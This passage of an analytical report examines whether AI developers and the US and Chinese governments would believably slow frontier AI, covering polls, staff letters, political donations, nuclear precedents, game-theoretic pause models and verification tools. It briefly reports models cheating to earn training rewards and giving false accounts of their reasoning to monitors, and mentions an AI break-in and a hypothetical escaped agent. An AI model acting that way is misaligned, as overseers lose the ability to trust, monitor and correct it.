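Other measures of opinion did worsen, but much of that happened before July. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026. The last round of interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August, so many respondents may have answered before they could have heard of the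 break-in.

In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That change is within the usual margin of error for samples of this size, and both polls came after the July disclosures. By September, people had also heard an Anthropic researcher warn of human extinction and executives call for a slower pace.

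The break-ins may have changed which arguments persuade people, even if they didn't change how many want AI to slow down. The research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that one message worked with men and women on both sides. The message began with complaints about jobs, data centres and harm to children, then raised the Hugging Face break-in, and ended by warning of future catastrophe. Focus groups can't show how many voters would respond this way, but they suggest how a campaign could use an incident to connect everyday complaints with fears of losing control.

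### Staff as an audience

A developer can ignore a hostile poll more easily than hostile researchers, because it needs researchers to train a leading model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The writer Dean Ball, who also signed, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, thezvi reports. Another signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%.

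The letter is weaker evidence of staff pressure than the number of signatures suggests. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Employees at either company could therefore sign without defying management, and signing did not commit them to refuse work or resign. A rival could infer that many researchers would welcome a joint slowdown, but it had little reason to think they would force their own employer to stop first.

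An employee gives up much more by resigning than by signing a letter. Afisha Daily's *Axios* reports that at least ten people had left leading AI companies over the risks by mid-2025, and the Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction in September 2026 did so while publicly quitting. But resignations also remove the people most likely to object later. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a dangerous training run, and 100 of them leave, the share who would refuse falls from 30% to 22%. A rival might take the departures as a sign that the company was about to slow down, even though they had made it easier for the company to continue.

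On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some of its sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Infobae describes two of the problems. As models became more capable, they got better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and some gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

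This report gave rivals reasons both to slow down and to speed up. Worried staff make a slowdown more likely, and the problems they described probably affect other developers' models too. But the sources also said that the unreleased models were far more capable than anything on sale, which gives a competitor a reason to hurry. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If they did, releases would stop while development continued, and a rival that judged them by their releases would wrongly conclude that they were holding back development.

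Axios had more than two dozen sources, but they can't show how common these fears were among thousands of employees. The article probably didn't cause the announcements of 30 November. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay in reply to Axios, and Pachocki had presented part of OpenAI's proposal two days before the article appeared.

### Political money

Executives can also spend money to stop public opinion from becoming law. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates it considers hostile to AI, and pledged another $25 million for 2026. In February, he argued that the public was growing more cautious and that he wanted to support politicians who backed AI despite its unpopularity, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.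 Worsening opinion was therefore a reason for him to give more. Such a donation makes it easier to continue later, as a large order for chips does, so rivals could reasonably treat it as a sign of resolve.

By early October, Brockman had cancelled the second donation. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) quotes an internal message in which he said the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Mint reports that he later told a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed safety and innovation went together, but that people had come to see the group as opposing that idea. His donations had already made some staff uncomfortable and prompted the QuitGPT campaign, which urged customers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

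Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who wants stricter rules, said the cancellation showed that "the pressure is working." The cancellation is good evidence that Brockman cares about staff and reputation, but poor evidence that OpenAI would slow down. Cancelling saved him $25 million, and Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) notes that he had already given the first $25 million. The election was less than a month away, so the group had already had most of the campaign to spend that money.

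Meta's retreat is even harder to interpret. Mostly in July and August, it took back $25 million of the $65 million it had committed to the midterm elections, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't say more. Meta may have feared a backlash, or it may have needed less money once the primaries were over.

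*The New York Times*, quoted by Common Dreams, found that candidates backed by the four largest AI groups almost always won. This overstates the groups' influence, because some of their money went to front-runners who would probably have won anyway. Even so, a developer with supporters in Congress has less to fear from polls that show public opposition.

### What nuclear accidents did to reactor programmes

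Nuclear power offers a longer record of how accidents affect opinion and policy. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Governments around the world were reacting to the same accident, but they did very different things:

| Country | What happened to its reactors | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The government shut the oldest reactors within days and passed a law that summer to close the rest by 2022 | The last three closed in April 2023 |
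| Japan | Every reactor was out of service by May 2012 | Apart from two that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015 |
| China | The government suspended approvals of new reactors | About 19 months |
| United States | Regulators reviewed safety and approved two new reactors in February 2012 | There was no general halt |

The effect on opinion varied just as widely. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy both shortly before the accident and a year later. In Japan, supporters of restarting reactors first outnumbered opponents in polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun in February 2023, almost twelve years after the accident.

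Germany's reaction was so strong partly because opponents of nuclear power were already organised. Germany had a large protest movement, a Green party that could win votes on the issue, and an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power, which Angela Merkel's government had relaxed months before the accident. Sixteen days after the accident, her party was voted out in the state of Baden-Württemberg after nearly six decades in government, and a Green became premier. Germany also got less than a quarter of its electricity from reactors, while France got about three-quarters from them and kept them running. China's leaders wanted more electricity and didn't have to face voters.

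Germany's law phasing out nuclear power stayed in force after the public support that produced it had faded. When the last reactors closed, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the exit was wrong. A rival forecasting how long public pressure will hold a developer back should therefore pay more attention to whether that pressure has produced a law than to the latest poll.

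People can also blame an accident for a decline that had already begun. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

Public pressure probably has to be stronger to stop an AI developer than to close a nuclear reactor, because a developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Germany could replace its nuclear power with electricity from other sources without falling behind in a race.

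### Is public opinion too diffuse to stop a developer?

Most people who want slower AI may not care enough to change their vote, their job or their subscription. If so, a developer can safely ignore them, and its rivals should expect it to do so. The polls fit this view fairly well, because large majorities have favoured caution since 2023 and companies have still released increasingly powerful models. A rival learns almost nothing about OpenAI's plans from another poll in which 64% say AI is moving too fast, because opinion was much the same when OpenAI was racing hardest.

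Congress has also been slow to turn public opinion into law. In August, Senator Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that he and his colleagues would act if the three executives didn't pause, and in September he proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. The House was in recess until November. On the day Axios published its report about employees' fears, Senator Brian Schatz was still complaining about plans to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

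Germany shows that the objection can fail when an accident coincides with an election, an organised party and a policy that the government can quickly restore. American supporters of slower AI had an election in November 2026, but no party of their own. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage on AI, which makes it harder for voters to punish one by choosing the other. Staff are a much smaller group, but they can reach executives directly. They helped persuade Brockman to cancel a donation, though that is far easier than cancelling a training run.

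Local opposition to data centres may be a more serious constraint, because opponents know exactly which project they want to stop and often which local officials can refuse permission. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July. Views of AI in general had hardly changed since the spring, but opposition to a data centre near the respondent's home had risen 12 points, to 61%. The survey ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the incident can't explain the increase.

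If public opposition stops a developer from building a data centre, the developer has less computing power to train with. A company that has already built its data centres gains when a competitor can't build new ones. A rival that sees a developer lose a site should expect that developer to slow down for a while, but has no more reason than before to think the developer would agree to a joint stop.

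## How do the United States and China read each other's willingness to continue?

While a company that loses an AI race may lose its customers, a government may expect the winner to use AI to dominate it. A government that thinks it is about to lose might attack before its rival is ready. The United States and China therefore each need to know whether the other would stop and what it would do if it won.

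### When the loser can attack first

Patell and Guest study this second question by asking what would happen if the United States were about to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They use "restraint" narrowly, to mean not using that advantage to threaten other countries' survival, so the United States could be restrained and still race to build the technology.

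With China as the rival, their model runs as follows:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, while China knows only the odds.
2. The United States chooses a costly signal.
3. China sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
4. If China waits, the United States gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each side would lose 20 in a war and that China would lose 100 if the United States dominated it. Without a signal, China should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. An aggressive United States would gain 60 from dominating China, and a restrained one would gain nothing.

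The table shows what each of Quek's four kinds of cost achieves with these figures.

| Signal | Example | When the United States pays | Does it prevent an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | If it breaks the promise | Yes, if breaking it costs at least 60 |
| Sunk cost | Spending money it can't recover | At once | No, because an aggressive leader would pay too |
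| Installment cost | Committing itself to future payments | Later, whether or not it dominates China | No, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Assets deposited with a third party | At once, with the deposit returned if it doesn't dominate China | Yes, if the deposit is worth at least 60 |

Sunk and installment costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive leader gains more from avoiding an early war. A restrained United States would give up as much as 20 to prevent one, while an aggressive United States would give up as much as 80, because it would also keep the chance to gain 60 later. An aggressive leader would therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained one would make.

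Tied hands and deposits can prevent an attack without revealing anything about the leader. In Fearon's model, a signal can distinguish resolved governments from unresolved ones. Here, aggressive and non-aggressive leaders make the same promise, and China waits because even an aggressive leader would be worse off breaking it.

Patell and Guest find an exception. An aggressive leader would rather refuse to promise if it thinks that leaving its advantage unused would be worse for it than a war, and if breaking the promise would lower its payoff by at least 80. Its refusal reveals that it is aggressive. China attacks whenever it meets such a leader, so this is an uncomfortable solution.

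### Why certainty makes restraint harder to believe

A penalty of 60 may be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Governments usually punish one another in later dealings, but a dominant country could ignore such punishment. If AI made the United States vastly richer, a deposit that looks enormous today might become trivial.

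One of Patell and Guest's more practical ideas is to keep American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They acknowledge that this is far outside normal security policy. Even a modest gesture, such as new rules for AI weapons, could backfire by convincing China that such weapons are coming instead of reassuring it.

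A leader's intentions can also change between the signal and the moment of victory. With the figures above, China should attack if it believes the leader is restrained today but sees more than a 20% chance that the leader will turn aggressive, unless something else would hold the leader back. A penalty of at least 60 would also bind a leader who turns aggressive, so Patell and Guest's claim that such a change can break the tied-hands solution too doesn't follow from their payoffs. A change of leader matters only if the new leader would gain more from domination than it would lose from the old penalty.

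All of this assumes that the United States is certain to win if nobody stops it. That is the hardest case for preventing an attack, because China can't hope that the technology will disappoint or that China will catch up. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States is aggressive. If the US advantage is certain, the chance of domination is 50%, well above the 20% threshold at which China attacks. If China thinks the United States has only a 30% chance of gaining that advantage, the chance of domination falls to 15%, and China waits even without a signal.

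Weak signals become useful when an American advantage is possible but not certain. If China puts the chance of that advantage at 50% and the chance of American aggression at 50%, its estimated chance of domination is 25%. A diplomatic gesture that lowered its estimate of aggression to 35% would reduce the chance of domination to 17.5%, enough to prevent an attack. The same gesture would not prevent an attack if the advantage were certain. A startling demonstration by an American company could alarm Beijing by raising its estimate of the advantage, even if it revealed nothing about Washington's intentions.

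Doubt about the advantage is realistic because, to dominate a nuclear power, the United States would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest stress that this may be impossible. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Instead of starting a war, a government that fears losing might build its own AI more recklessly.

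### When would both governments stop?

Three models of state choice leave out the attack and describe when both countries would slow down. Their results differ mostly because they use different assumptions about what slowing down achieves.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, models two countries choosing between a normal and an accelerated pace. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first instead of 50%. Accelerating alone then adds 16 to its expected prize. If acceleration creates an expected loss of 10 for each country, each accelerates whatever the other does, which is a true prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 30, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

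However large the loss, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate. This is because the model assumes that the danger is as great with one country accelerating as with two, so once a rival accelerates, a country that holds back lowers its own chance of being first from 50% to 30% without making itself any safer. The model also assumes that somebody is certain to build AGI and that both countries assess the danger the same way.

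Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues round after round, with some chance each time that AGI arrives. Suppose the loss is 10 and each country must choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrives. The normal pace can last if a country earns enough more in each round by keeping to it than by accelerating alone. The difference must be about 0.7 if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10%, and 6 if the chance is 50%. The normal pace therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches.

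The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It models a leader and a laggard that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss can be worth as little as 0, and losing control harms both countries by an amount C.

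The table uses their formulas to show how large C must be before a country would pause, assuming the loser of a safe race gets nothing. "Low" and "moderate" uncertainty are their values of 0.1 and 0.2. If both countries make the same choice in the unequal race, the leader has an 88% chance of winning under low uncertainty and a 73% chance under moderate uncertainty.

| Decision | Low uncertainty | Moderate uncertainty |
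|---|---|---|
| Equal countries: pause if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal countries: pause even if the rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Leader: pause even if the laggard races | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Laggard: pause if the leader pauses | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Every threshold is lower under moderate uncertainty, so a pause is possible in more cases. Two equal countries that put C at 1 would race under low uncertainty, but under moderate uncertainty they would pause if they trusted each other. A smaller prize for winning also lowers the threshold. If the loser still gets 0.3, the threshold of 1.6 falls to about 0.8.

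Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty in their model as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, however, one country always wins, even if both pause. More uncertainty makes luck matter more in deciding the winner, so a country gains less by cutting corners on safety. Their "pause" is closer to slow, safe development than to a permanent halt, because neither country gives up the prize. The paper is therefore stronger support for an agreement to build superintelligence carefully than for an agreement never to build it.

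*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches the most pessimistic result, using the same reasoning as the argument that warning shots won't slow the race. Waiting doesn't protect a country if its rival's failed system would ruin both. In the earlier example, deploying costs 10, each country loses 100 if the system fails, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. With those numbers, deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 120, but each country would rather deploy than let its rival go first once the prize is above 20. Between 20 and 120, both rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss.

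Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it more cautious. His result again assumes that the rival will deploy if the country waits, and also that the winner takes nearly everything. With these figures, the dangerous range disappears if the loser gets about 45% of the prize.

Washington cannot tell from these results which situation it is in. If the danger seems small enough, both countries race whatever they think of each other's intentions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both pause if the danger seems large enough. Each government's beliefs about the other matter most between those extremes, where each would slow down only if it trusted the other to do so.

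### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 25 September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' versions. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, without saying that anyone will slow down.

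*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the usual name. The difference probably means little. Trump had adopted the phrase because he disliked the term "AI", so its use doesn't show that the two governments had agreed to discuss systems far more capable than people. Their timetables also differed slightly, with the White House saying that the next exchange would take place by November and China's State Council saying that it would be in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported that it would take place by November.

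Trump was sending the opposite message at the same time. He said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and three days later vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

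These remarks give Beijing only weak evidence that Trump would never stop, because he risked little by making them. A president who was willing to slow down jointly might say the same to please his supporters or to get better terms from Xi. The remarks are better evidence of what he would do alone. A government that had promised not to slow down would look weak if it then stopped first, so the remarks make a joint slowdown more likely than one that the United States begins and asks China to follow.

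On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

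Bessent was describing plans, none of which required either country to give up any capability. Still, the incident channel could be useful to governments that intend to keep racing. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese systems, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. Admitting a failure through the channel would also give the rival government better evidence about the danger than a speech would.

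### Does a company's pause say anything about Washington?

Beijing has good reason to treat an American company's abilities as belonging partly to the American state, because the US government can buy them. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers linked the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo to American state power. But a company's restraint doesn't transfer to the government in the same way, because if one company pauses, the government can buy from another.

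Anthropic's case shows how large the difference can be. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (June 2026), by researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre, recounts the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google.

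A Chinese official who read that history would learn that Anthropic was willing to lose government business and that the government would look for other suppliers. The Fudan researchers report that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone. The Fudan researchers suggested, apparently as a joke, that Trump and his commerce secretary had read Anthropic's case for a pause and decided to step in while they still could. But the order is little evidence of American restraint, because it restricted who could use the models without limiting how fast Anthropic could develop new ones.

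The Fudan researchers were reacting to a report that Anthropic published on 4 June. They describe it as a call for laboratories around the world to slow down or pause, but they quote a milder sentence from it, "it would be good for the world to have the option". They note that the company wanted any pause to be verified and to include both the United States and China.

They were unconvinced, noting that Anthropic had filed for its public offering three days before the report and released new models five days after it. They also cited reports that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model, including for offensive cyber operations. They argued that a company that helps American spies attack foreign networks is a poor advocate for a global pause. More broadly, they thought no state was inclined to restrict its own capabilities.

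This is one academic commentary, not Chinese policy, and much of its criticism came from Americans such as David Sacks and Gary Marcus. It appeared months before Anthropic delayed pretraining, when the company had given up almost nothing for the proposal. The delay addresses part of the criticism, but not the complaint about the NSA, which is the one most likely to matter to Beijing.

Suppose Beijing sees a 20% chance that Washington would join a mutual halt. A company might be slightly more likely to pause under a willing government, say 30% compared with 25% under an unwilling one. A pause would then raise Beijing's estimate only to 23%. If a willing president would talk defiantly 60% of the time and an unwilling one 90%, defiance after the pause would lower the estimate from 23% to 17%. In this example, both events change Beijing's estimate only a little, though the president's defiance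 more than offsets the company's pause.

A pause by Anthropic is, if anything, better evidence of the company's restraint when the president opposes slowing down, because the company risks angering an important customer and regulator. Beijing could reasonably believe that Anthropic is sincere and still expect the United States to continue.

### Would China catch up or slow down?

Many Americans who oppose a pause assume that Chinese developers would use it to overtake American ones, and some evidence supports this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves) in July 2024 that China couldn't remain a follower in AI forever. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a route to artificial superintelligence, backed by an investment plan of about $53 billion. American companies have also accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models.

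Wu made his announcement in a September 2025 speech, the month before the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues repeat a critic's account that wrongly places the announcement shortly after that call. The speech shows that Alibaba was ambitious, but not that it saw an American call for restraint as an opportunity.

It is also unclear how much a Chinese developer could gain from a short American pause. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A pause of six weeks wouldn't lift the embargo. It would give Chinese developers time to copy what American companies had already released, but if those companies also stopped releasing models, there would be less to copy.

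The case that China shares an interest in slowing down starts with its leaders' warnings about AI. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That September, Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published version 2.0 of a national AI safety framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which lists loss of control among the risks. Prominent Chinese scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have joined Western colleagues in calling for international red lines.

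These statements are better evidence that China wants AI to be controllable than that it wants to slow down. Beijing could pursue both safety and speed, as Washington says it does. China's agreement to an incident channel fits either view, since a country determined to catch up would also want to know about dangerous accidents.

Both views can be right. In the table above, a leader under low uncertainty would pause alone once losing control seemed 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, but a laggard wouldn't join the pause until it seemed 3.6 times as bad. China could therefore be just as worried as the United States and still race while the Americans paused, which would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

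The American pauses of 2026 were a poor test of China's willingness to slow down. They lasted days or weeks, and other American companies kept working, so a Chinese developer had little reason to slow down in return. Better evidence would be a Chinese company or ministry postponing an announced plan while the leading American developers were stopped.

The United States would lose its lead if a pause let China catch up. But the pause would also make a preventive attack by China less likely, because China would have less to fear from waiting if it expected to catch up.

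## Can outside checks make a pause believable?

Outsiders could confirm little about the pauses of 2026 except that the releases didn't happen. Inspectors could tell rivals more, but this would help only if each developer would rather slow down alongside its rival than race against it.

### When slowing down together pays

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can only race or stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety, which includes society's readiness for AI and research on controlling it, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1.

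There is no danger unless the most advanced technology is ahead of safety. When it is, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk of one stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because the technology already built stays ahead until safety catches up. Firms that are *pacing* stay level with safety by advancing at the same speed.

Suppose two equal firms start level with safety. Let r be the discount rate, g the speed of safety, α the own gain and β the erosion by the rival. If both pace forever, their profits grow slowly and safely. Measured in multiples of current profit, pacing is worth:

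P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster until a disaster ends them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from this starting point worth as much as it is under the actual, changing one. Calling it h, racing is worth:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Pacing pays at least as well as racing when the bottom of the first fraction is no larger than the bottom of the second:

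r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + h, or h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side of the last inequality is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow to the speed of safety. If safety moves at 0.4, each firm's own gain is 0.5, and the erosion is 0.25, then the effective hazard must be at least 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. With a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5, while racing is worth about 6.7 at an effective hazard of 0.10 and 4 at 0.20.

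A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses (1 − g)α of growth, or 0.30 here, and its rival's progress erodes its profits as fast as before. This creates three regions:

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Both race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Both may pace or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other |
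| Above 0.30 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens no longer is |

These results apply to plans that depend only on each firm's progress and on progress in safety. Beliefs about the rival matter most in the middle region, where each firm would match its rival's choice to pace or race. Above 0.30, a firm that is ahead does better by pacing for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

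Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at a rate of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the two boundaries would fall to 0.075 and 0.15. But developers already far ahead of safety may not wait for it. With a constant hazard of 0.20, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.8 units of time, even though a disaster would take 5 units on average to occur. Executives who say safety needs time to catch up are probably describing a race that has already passed the safe boundary, so it matters how far behind safety is.

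### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which rivals can't see the model. Each firm paces as long as it believes the other is pacing, and races if it discovers otherwise. The threat of a renewed race discourages cheating, but a cheater can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out.

Pacing fails in the lowest region however short the delay, survives in the middle region only if the delay is short enough, and can survive any delay in the highest. With the values above and a constant hazard, we calculate from their formula that the longest delay pacing can survive is about 0.3 units of time at a hazard of 0.16, 1.8 at 0.20 and 4.6 at 0.25. Firms that only just prefer pacing therefore need to see each other's unreleased models almost immediately.

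Better visibility makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an AI model creates neither profit nor danger until it is released. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased model can do damage, so secret progress is more dangerous in practice than they assume.

### Evaluators inside the company

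One way to shorten the delay is to let outsiders work inside a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised evaluators ongoing access like that of employees and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

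A rival could learn from METR whether Anthropic follows its stated safety practices, and perhaps whether a postponed training run has not begun, but only when METR published. METR's team had been in place for six weeks when Anthropic announced its November delay, but the announcement didn't name anyone who had confirmed the delay.

Evaluators can miss things, especially when there are only six. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. A large pretraining run would be hard to hide from them, and harder than a promising experiment, because it occupies many chips for weeks.

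The evaluators' independence is also a problem, because the companies choose them. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. thezvi praised the original promise but thought the companies had given less access than an employee has.

### Reports of capabilities and incidents

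Developers can also report on their unreleased models themselves. If they did so as soon as they had test results, rivals wouldn't have to wait for a release to learn what a new model could do, as they had to with Mythos. If a developer reported an incident, rivals would learn more about the danger than about the developer's speed.

The report is weaker evidence because the developer writes it. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A developer could leave out its best model or test it half-heartedly. If it reports no incidents, it may have been careful, or it may not have looked.

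thezvi doubts that a legal requirement would prevent this, because a determined company could satisfy the wording of almost any reporting rule. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's transparency law, SB 53, alongside its own policy. Independent audits would make omissions riskier, but only if the auditors could see more than the report.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

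Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the process by which each AI model speeds up work on the next.

A fixed wait adds proportionally more time as development gets faster. If a new generation takes 180 days to develop, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to that time. If AI cut development to 30 days, the same wait could add 47%, and a 90-day wait could make each generation take four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

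A rival that trusted the rule would know that a new model wasn't yet speeding up its competitor's research. But the rival would learn of a violation only from someone who could see how the company used the model. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Research on making a model follow instructions better, for example, could also make it more useful. Lotz reports that Anthropic regards the wait as experimental.

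### Limits based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki's proposed limits rely on *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. Researchers calculate the log-perplexity by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

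Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a safety milestone, such as a replacement for the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

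Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so if they published it promptly, rivals could learn about a new model months before its release. But Davidmanheim warned that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

If two models have the same total log-loss of 910 on a passage, they predict it equally well, but their scores per token can differ. A company that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens would report 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,700 would report 0.54 and seem to have broken a limit that bars scores below 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Developers would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data, since a model that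 has already seen the text will predict it too well.

Even a fair comparison would miss a lot because, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although later stages of training had made the models far more capable. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still race by improving those later stages. Pachocki's proposal would need other measurements too, and it allows for them.

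### Audits that can stop a model

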